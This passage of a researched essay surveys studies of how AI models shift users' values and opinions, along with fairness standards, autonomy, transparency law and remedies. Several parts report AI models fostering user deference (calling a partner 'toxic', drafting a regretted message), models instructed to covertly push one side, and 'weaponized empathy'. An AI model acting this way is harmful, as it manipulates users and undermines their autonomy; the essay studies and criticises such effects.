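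Post-training may cause much of the convergence. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays with a base model, with a model trained on human feedback, or alone. The model trained on feedback made different people's essays more alike, but the base model did not.

### Whether thought converges too

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) warns that people who rely on the same few models may come to reason alike as well as write alike. Most of the evidence, however, concerns text. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the style more uniform without changing the core content. Other experiments found that people who use ChatGPT to look for ideas come up with similar ones, but those experiments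 covered only what people produce while using it. To show that people's thinking has converged, researchers would have to test them after they stop.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) did this for values in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to advise the writers of three real Reddit posts asking for help. One writer was a 23-year-old who had arranged to move out but provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability. After giving each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their own values. AI was involved only in the second dilemma, which 150 participants discussed with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The models had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything, and these instructions mentioned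 no particular values.

After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones. On the questionnaire's six-point scale, they moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further in this direction than the people who had read the summary (*d* of 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the change came from values such as achievement and power. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost vanished. Although the group had shifted toward personal interests, people's rankings of their values did not become detectably more alike, and neither did their advice.

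The direction of the shift fits the individualist advice that Jeripity Venkata found in leading assistants. But the experiment compared talking to a model only with reading. No group discussed the dilemma with another person or spent the time thinking alone. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than the reading. Discussing someone's choice between a career and a family for ten minutes might make ambition more prominent, whether the discussion is with a model or a person. All three models had similar effects, so the results cannot separate a leaning that the models share from the effect of conversation itself.

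### From training data to a changed mind

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers from online panels, whose essays had no consequences for them. People might check their writing more carefully when it matters to them, as in a letter to a relative. Most of the studies also lasted a single session. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the task but not weeks after it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats changed people's moral judgements for two weeks, but that chatbot had instructions to change them. Small shifts might add up over a year of daily use, or other influences might cancel each one within hours.

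The larger gap is between research on training and research on users. Studies of training usually measure only the model's output. Waight and colleagues, for instance, showed that training on state-scripted news makes a model's answers more favourable to China's government, but not that those answers change anyone's opinion of it. Studies of users test either a model that researchers told what to argue or a commercial model whose training data are secret. If such a model affects its users, nobody can tell which part of its training was responsible.

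*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closest to covering the whole path from biased training data to users' judgements. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. An AI system trained on slightly biased human answers learned a stronger version of the bias. Other people who then saw its answers changed their own in about a third of the cases where it disagreed with them, and their judgements became more biased. But the system classified images, and people are probably less attached to a first impression of some faces than to their view of the death penalty.

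To trace the full path from training data to users' opinions, researchers could train two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their slant on a few subjects, and give both the same post-training. After checking that the models lean differently without being instructed to, they would randomly assign volunteers to use one of the models, or none, for their ordinary writing and questions over several months. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which randomly assigned people to one of six models and one of 12 policy topics, shows that the volunteer trial is practical. A cheaper version could use the two copies of Qwen that Elbouanani and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and Grokipedia, which have so far debated only simulated users.

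The researchers would measure participants' opinions before the study, at the end and some months later, each time without the model. They would include topics on which the two corpora do not differ. If the two groups' opinions diverged only on the slanted topics, the training text would be the cause.

The study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, each group needs about 16/*d*² people. An effect as large as the one on beliefs in the 2023 experiment would require 400 people per group. If an ordinary leaning had half the effect of a deliberate one, each group would need 1,600. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones would reduce these numbers, but the researchers would have to recruit extra people because some would drop out over the months.

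## What fairness and autonomy require

Books, friends and newspapers change people's opinions, so a study that traced a change in users' opinions to a model's training text would not by itself show that anyone had done wrong. To show wrongdoing, we would also need a standard of fairness, for how an assistant should treat people who disagree, or a standard of autonomy, for when a person's views count as their own.

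### Four answers to one question

Should the law make adult children support their ageing parents? India has had such a law since 2007, and Sweden has none. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of Indians and 30% of Swedes favour one, and that users in both countries put the question to the same assistant. Four plausible standards of fairness lead to different replies:

| Standard | Replies in India | Replies in Sweden |
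|---|---|---|
| Mirror the population | 80% favour the law | 30% favour it |
| Give each side equal room | Both cases, at equal length | The same |
| Follow the best evidence | What such laws do to old people's incomes and to families | The same, unless Swedish pensions change the effects |
| Fit the user's community | All favour the law | All oppose it |

Mirroring and community fit are both based on national opinion, but they conflict. An assistant that mirrors Indian opinion gives a fifth of its Indian users the case against the law, so that its replies as a whole match the split in public opinion, whereas one that fits the community gives every Indian user the majority's answer.

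Whether a measured gap is unfair also depends on the standard of fairness used. Jeripity Venkata found that assistants gave Nigerian users much more individualist advice than Nigerians' survey answers would suggest. This gap violates the standards of mirroring and community fit. It violates equal room only if the replies left out the case for putting family first. Evidence alone cannot settle how much a person owes their relatives.

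Minorities fare differently under each standard. With mirroring, a view that 2% of people hold appears in one reply in fifty, so most users never see it. People over 80 have the most at stake in this question, but they would count only in proportion to their numbers. Equal room gives the 20% of Indians who oppose the law more space than their numbers would, but a reply with two sides may leave out those who want the state to pay. The evidence standard protects an unpopular view that is right, but it can draw only on what somebody recorded, and the care provider in the earlier example recorded falls but not afternoons in the garden. Community fit is the hardest on minorities, because an Indian woman whose father beat her would be told that she ought to support him.

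None of the four standards can deal on its own with views hostile to other people's rights. Suppose some people in both countries think that daughters should give up their jobs to provide care and that sons should not. Under mirroring, a system repeats this view as often as people hold it, and under community fit, it endorses the view wherever most people agree. Equal room needs a rule for which views count as sides. Evidence can show what happens to the daughters' incomes, but not that the law should treat them and their brothers equally. Each standard therefore needs an added principle, such as equal basic rights for everyone. Some users reject that principle, so a developer who adopts it has taken a position and should say so.

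A sensible assistant would probably combine these standards. It would follow the evidence on factual points, give the main reasons on each side where values differ, and describe views hostile to others' rights without endorsing them. It would learn about the user's circumstances from the user, not their location. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel's aim of finding "fair principles for alignment that receive reflective endorsement" from people whose moral beliefs vary widely. That is a better aim than matching a population's views, but nobody yet knows which principles would receive such endorsement.

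### Being believed and being understood

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that people can also be treated unfairly as sources of knowledge. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about a speaker's identity makes a listener believe them less than they deserve. Fricker's main example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is black.

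Hermeneutical injustice occurs when society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of their own experience, because people like them have had little part in shaping its concepts. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. Nobody had yet coined the term "sexual harassment", so she gave "personal reasons" for leaving and was refused unemployment benefits.

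Testimonial injustice describes most quality filtering poorly. The copy of GPT-3's filter that discarded a third of home inspectors' pages did so mainly because of their subject and style, and nobody disbelieved the inspectors. Fricker also describes a silent version, in which prejudice keeps people from ever asking a group what it knows. But a developer may use Wikipedia as a model of quality because it is free and tidy, without any prejudice against the people it leaves out.

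The dialect tests fit Fricker's idea much better. Törnberg's models were less likely to call a writer intelligent when the text was in African American Language, which is close to what Fricker's jury does. The writer loses standing because of a prejudice that people expressed in the training text, so it matters little whether a program can itself be prejudiced. But the tests measured judgements of character. A closer test would give models the same factual claim in two dialects and record how often they accept it.

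Hermeneutical injustice describes missing data better, partly because it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. When C4's blocklist deleted gay people's accounts of their own lives along with the pornography, it removed some of the words they had used to explain themselves. The care provider's form has no option that describes the woman who manages well with her daughter next door, and the effect is similar. An assistant trained on many such records might never suggest her arrangement to the worried son.

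Unlike Wood, who had no word for what had happened to her, people whose writing is missing from a corpus often have words that outsiders don't use. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus described this in 2012, arguing that marginalised groups develop their own concepts and that more powerful people refuse to learn them. A developer can help by collecting more text from these groups. But a gap in a corpus is unjust only if it leaves people worse off when they try to understand their situation or explain it to others.

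### When a belief is a person's own

The philosopher John Christman has argued since the 1990s that a belief or value is a person's own if they would still accept it after reflecting on how they came to hold it. Suppose the worried son now thinks his mother's safety matters more than her wishes, and then learns that the assistant emphasized falls because its training data was full of stories about them. He might decide that the stories were a fair warning, in which case his belief would pass Christman's test, or he might feel tricked, in which case it would fail.

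This test can fail because the influence that shaped a person's opinions may also have shaped their reflection on them. A woman brought up to obey her brothers may look back on her upbringing and approve of it. Christman therefore requires that nothing distort the person's reflection, but someone has to decide what counts as distortion. The test is also hypothetical for most people, who will never find out where their opinions came from.

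Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's influential *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Persuasion openly gives people reasons, while coercion takes away their acceptable options in a way they notice. Manipulation works only while its target doesn't notice it, which is why people feel used when they discover it.

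Under this definition, the writing assistants that researchers secretly instructed to favour one side come close to manipulation. An ordinary model's unplanned leaning does not, because nobody intends it. Chinese officials who script a newspaper article intend to influence its readers, but an American company that trains a model on the article does not. The user's belief can still fail Christman's test, since people may disown a belief they picked up by accident. Complaints about autonomy therefore cover more cases than complaints about manipulation.

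The warnings in the writing experiments failed, which poses a difficulty for both accounts. Participants had been warned about the influence but evidently could not identify which of their own thoughts it had affected, and showing people how an influence affects their thinking is much harder than telling them it exists.

### Teachers and newspapers

Influencing people's opinions is not wrong in itself. A teacher chooses which causes of a war to mention, an editor chooses what goes on the front page, and nobody could form opinions without such help. The case for holding chatbots to a stricter standard rests on the circumstances in which they influence people.

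One reply is that AI models reach far more people than a teacher does. A biased teacher misleads a few classes, and next year's teacher may lean the other way. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so a model's errors do not cancel out in this way. But a national curriculum also reaches every child in a country, and most people accept this because parents can read the textbooks and voters can change the government. Scale is therefore a good reason to expect similar scrutiny of AI models, but it does little to show that their influence is different in kind.

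A stronger reply is that an assistant's answer usually gives no sign of whose writing shaped it, whereas most regular readers of the *Guardian* know which way it leans and read it accordingly. Newspapers hide things too, especially the stories they decide not to run, but readers can find some of those in a rival paper.

Someone who dislikes a newspaper can also buy another one. Changing assistants may achieve less, because the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared contain almost the same political stances, and most models give similar answers to surveys about values. Switching may achieve more where models differ, as Gemini and Grok do in how they describe politicians. People can also still get other views from newspapers and relatives.

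### Value judgements handed to an assistant

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often real conversations put users' autonomy at risk. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the study used 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out purely technical chats, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest so that no researcher had to read them.

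The study separates the potential for harm from harm visible in the conversation. It rates the potential for distorted value judgements as "none" if the assistant helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. It rates the potential as "severe" if the user systematically hands moral judgement over to the assistant, for example by saying that they trust only its ethical guidance. In typical cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and the assistant called their partner "toxic" or told them to leave.

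Sharma and colleagues counted a conversation as actual distortion only if the user adopted a moral view from the assistant and then regretted or disowned it because of the assistant's influence. They counted a change of view as real moral learning if the user argued back, connected the new view with things they already cared about, and treated the decision as their own. Someone who says "I've decided" has probably learned something, while "you convinced me", followed by regret, suggests distortion. The researchers did not count correcting a factual mistake that had led someone to a moral view as distortion. Where the evidence was unclear, they used the default label "unknown".

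Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 2,100 had severe potential for distorted value judgements, or roughly 700 in the sample. About 1 in 70 had mild potential. When the count also includes potential for distorted factual beliefs and for actions that conflict with the user's values, moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The researchers found no case of actual value distortion in the sample, but they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their own values (0.018%), for instance by sending an ex-partner a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it.

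The study found no cases of actual value distortion, but this is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the definition requires the user to return to the same conversation and complain. It would miss a person whose values had changed permanently without their noticing, which is the case that most worries critics. The study's check on its classifier was also lenient. Over 95% of ratings fell within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that was not severe.

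The researchers ran the same classification on more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions, got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where users showed signs of actual distortion in their values or actions, so this sample evidently did contain some cases of value distortion. Low ratings are expected in those cases because the definition includes regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

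This matters for training because developers use people's ratings to decide which replies to reinforce. In another test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of deference, then used one of Anthropic's reward models to select among them. Selecting by its scores did not much change how often replies encouraged deference. The reward model had not learned the users' apparent preference for such replies, but it did not discourage them either.

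*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why ratings are a poor guide here. A person who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. A record of preferences therefore cannot distinguish a change of values they would endorse from one that others pushed them into.

The study's idea of autonomy is also open to question. Sharma and colleagues treat values as "something that each person must discover for themselves", an idea they connect with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Many people believe instead that they should learn right and wrong from their elders or their religion. The researchers accept that deference is not always harmful, but they still give the best rating on their scale to an assistant that directs users back to their own values. The scale may therefore have the same individualist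 leaning that other studies have found in assistants' advice.

### Publishing what went into the model

If hidden sources are part of the problem, disclosure is the natural remedy. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts these at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) explains that free, open-source models are exempt from much of the Act's paperwork but not from this duty.

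Companies fill in a six-page template covering public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data, along with the steps they take to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, companies must list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped.

Compliance began slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found four summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, giving it a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. In response to the template's question about whether the company trained on public data, the document states that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

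By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still seemed to need one. The lab gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. These grades reflect the lab's own weighting of 242 questions and count optional fields as compulsory, so a C does not mean a company has broken the law. The lab's August post, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), reports that no company had named the specific websites it crawls.

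Even a perfect summary would reveal little about a model's perspective. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the summary mainly as a way to help copyright holders. The template does not cover who wrote the text, which way it leans or which quality filter selected it. With a list of domains, outsiders could attempt something like Ceron and colleagues' rough check on news outlets, but not their main analysis, which required the documents themselves. The template's questions about synthetic data could be more useful, because they cover the models that generated the data, and a model can pass on its tendencies through text it generates.

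Ceron and colleagues want governments to enforce more openness about training data so that researchers can monitor models. Companies object that their choice of data is a trade secret, and the template already allows for some confidentiality. Giving vetted researchers access to samples would meet much of this objection. This access would help users only indirectly, but outsiders who can trace a model's leaning to its data can press the developer to correct it, without relying on each user to notice it.

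Voluntary documentation rarely describes a dataset's sources, biases or limitations. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of 11,682 popular datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and data. Only 3.5% of the datasets' description pages described the source data, and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations.

### Rules about what models may say

Governments can also regulate a model's political leaning directly. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "unbiased AI principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts. The rules do not cover what companies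 offer the public.

There is a good case for a rule like this, because taxpayers of every party pay for these systems and equal room for their views is a reasonable standard for a civil servant's software. The order also lets companies comply by disclosing the judgements they have built in, which helps address the concern about hidden influence. But it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and names no dogma of the right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government was using its buying power to push its own views on companies that also serve everyone else.

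The word "intentionally" limits the order further. Much of the evidence suggests that political leanings come from training text that nobody chose for its politics. A developer could therefore satisfy the rule on partisan judgements without changing any of these leanings. A developer that tried to remove them by changing the corpus or the preference data would be making deliberate choices about political balance, and might find it harder to show that it had complied.

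China's rules go much further. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. They require content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also require developers to prevent discrimination on grounds including ethnicity, belief, sex and age. Technical requirements from 2024 extend this to training data. Developers should not use a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, which includes text contrary to core socialist values. Under the same requirements, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Some of the acceptable questions concern China's political system, so a developer cannot comply by making a model that avoids politics altogether.

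These rules fail the standard of equal room, and Freedom House, an American democracy group, has criticised them as an extension of censorship to chatbots. A defender could appeal to community fit and argue that the models express values most Chinese people share. That may be true, but censorship removes the evidence needed to check it. The effects also reach beyond China, since DeepSeek's model answered questions about China more favourably than GPT-4o did, even in English.

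Both governments' rules share a weakness. A government that enforces neutrality has to define it, and the government is a party to many of the disputes. Rules about procedure are safer. For example, a government could require developers to test their systems in several languages for leanings and publish the results, without deciding what the results should be.

### Showing many views or fitting one

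In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three kinds of "pluralistic alignment." An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers in one reply. A steerable model takes on whichever perspective the user or developer chooses. A distributional model gives different answers in the proportions found in some population, which is the mirroring standard.

Presenting a range of views supports autonomy, because users can see that they have a choice and what the reasons are. It also helps minorities if their view is included. The weakness is that the developer, or a model trained on the same lopsided text, decides which views are "reasonable". Long lists of perspectives can also be tiresome. The worried son needs some help deciding, and a survey of world opinion on filial duty may leave him no closer to a decision.

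Steering avoids this but works unreliably, as Santurkar and colleagues found when they told models to answer as members of a group. An assistant could instead infer a person's values from past conversations. Yun and colleagues tried this with 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month. The AI predicted their answers to a 57-item values questionnaire moderately well overall, but it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. These errors resemble the individualist leaning in assistants' advice, so personalisation may bring back the default it was meant to replace.

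After seeing what the AI had inferred, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, even though its accuracy was moderate. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its knowledge of what people care about to mislead them. In Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's terms, a record of someone's values also reveals weaknesses that can be exploited. Steering is less risky when the user picks the perspective openly and can see and correct what the system has stored.

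Edelman and colleagues object that neither preferences nor written principles have a structure that shows how a value is justified. They want models to represent values together with the reasons for them. In one of their examples, an assistant answering a health question works out that the user wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. The worried son ought to ask his mother which of these she wants more. They admit that such methods are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

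### Asking the public

Another remedy is to let people outside an AI company help write its model's principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The researchers then trained one model on each document. The model trained on the public's principles showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of the BBQ test and did about as well at language and mathematics. The two models showed similar political leanings on OpinionQA.

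The unchanged politics is unsurprising, because the organisers kept only statements that won support across the different groups of voters. This excluded both a statement that would have put the common good before individual rights and one that would have put individual liberty before collective welfare. Assistants' advice seems to lean to one side on this question, and when the public's principles don't cover it, the model's answer has to come from its earlier training.

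Requiring broad agreement protects minorities from rules that only a majority wants, but it also blocks rules that a minority needs and others don't care about. Only Americans could take part, although people all over the world use Claude, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result. In 2025, OpenAI consulted more than 1,000 people from several countries about its own principles and adopted some of their suggestions, again at its own discretion. Public input like this makes principles more legitimate than they would be if a few employees had written them alone. To affect a model's leanings, organisers would also have to ask people about the disagreements, and about what an assistant should do when the public is split.

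### Models built closer to home

Countries and communities can also build their own models. This answers the complaint about a lack of alternatives, and local developers are more likely to notice when a model gets their customs wrong. These projects have been more open so far. In AI Accountability Lab's gradings, the Swiss model Apertus and models from the French groups Pleias and OpenLLM France mostly have an A or A+ for transparency, well above the grades of the large American companies. Poland's Bielik and the Polish government's PLLuM have a B+. Small projects may find openness easier because they have fewer secrets to protect and less risk of being sued.

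A local developer does not guarantee a local perspective. SpeakLeash built the Polish model Bielik by further training a model from the French company Mistral. It added Polish legal and administrative text, and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, which most developers would ignore, but Bielik still started from whatever Mistral's model had learned in pretraining. Apertus shares two large datasets with the American model Olmo 3, according to Ceron and colleagues, who for that reason did not include both models in their comparison. The post-trained Arabic model did not move towards Arab values on a survey, which suggests that the starting point can matter a great deal, although the survey was in English.

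Training a model from scratch requires far more text than many languages have online. It also raises the question of who counts as local, since a national model could present the views of the capital's majority as those of the whole country. A carelessly built Polish model might serve Kashubian speakers as badly as an American one serves Poles. Where the state controls the press, a model trained mainly on domestic text would probably favour the government more than a foreign model would.

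The case for local models therefore depends on evidence that hardly exists yet. The Dublin grades measure how well developers describe their data, not the content of the models' replies. Researchers could give Apertus, Bielik and the leading American assistants the same requests for advice, in each country's languages, and ask people there to judge the replies. They would need to include people from minorities and ask them separately.
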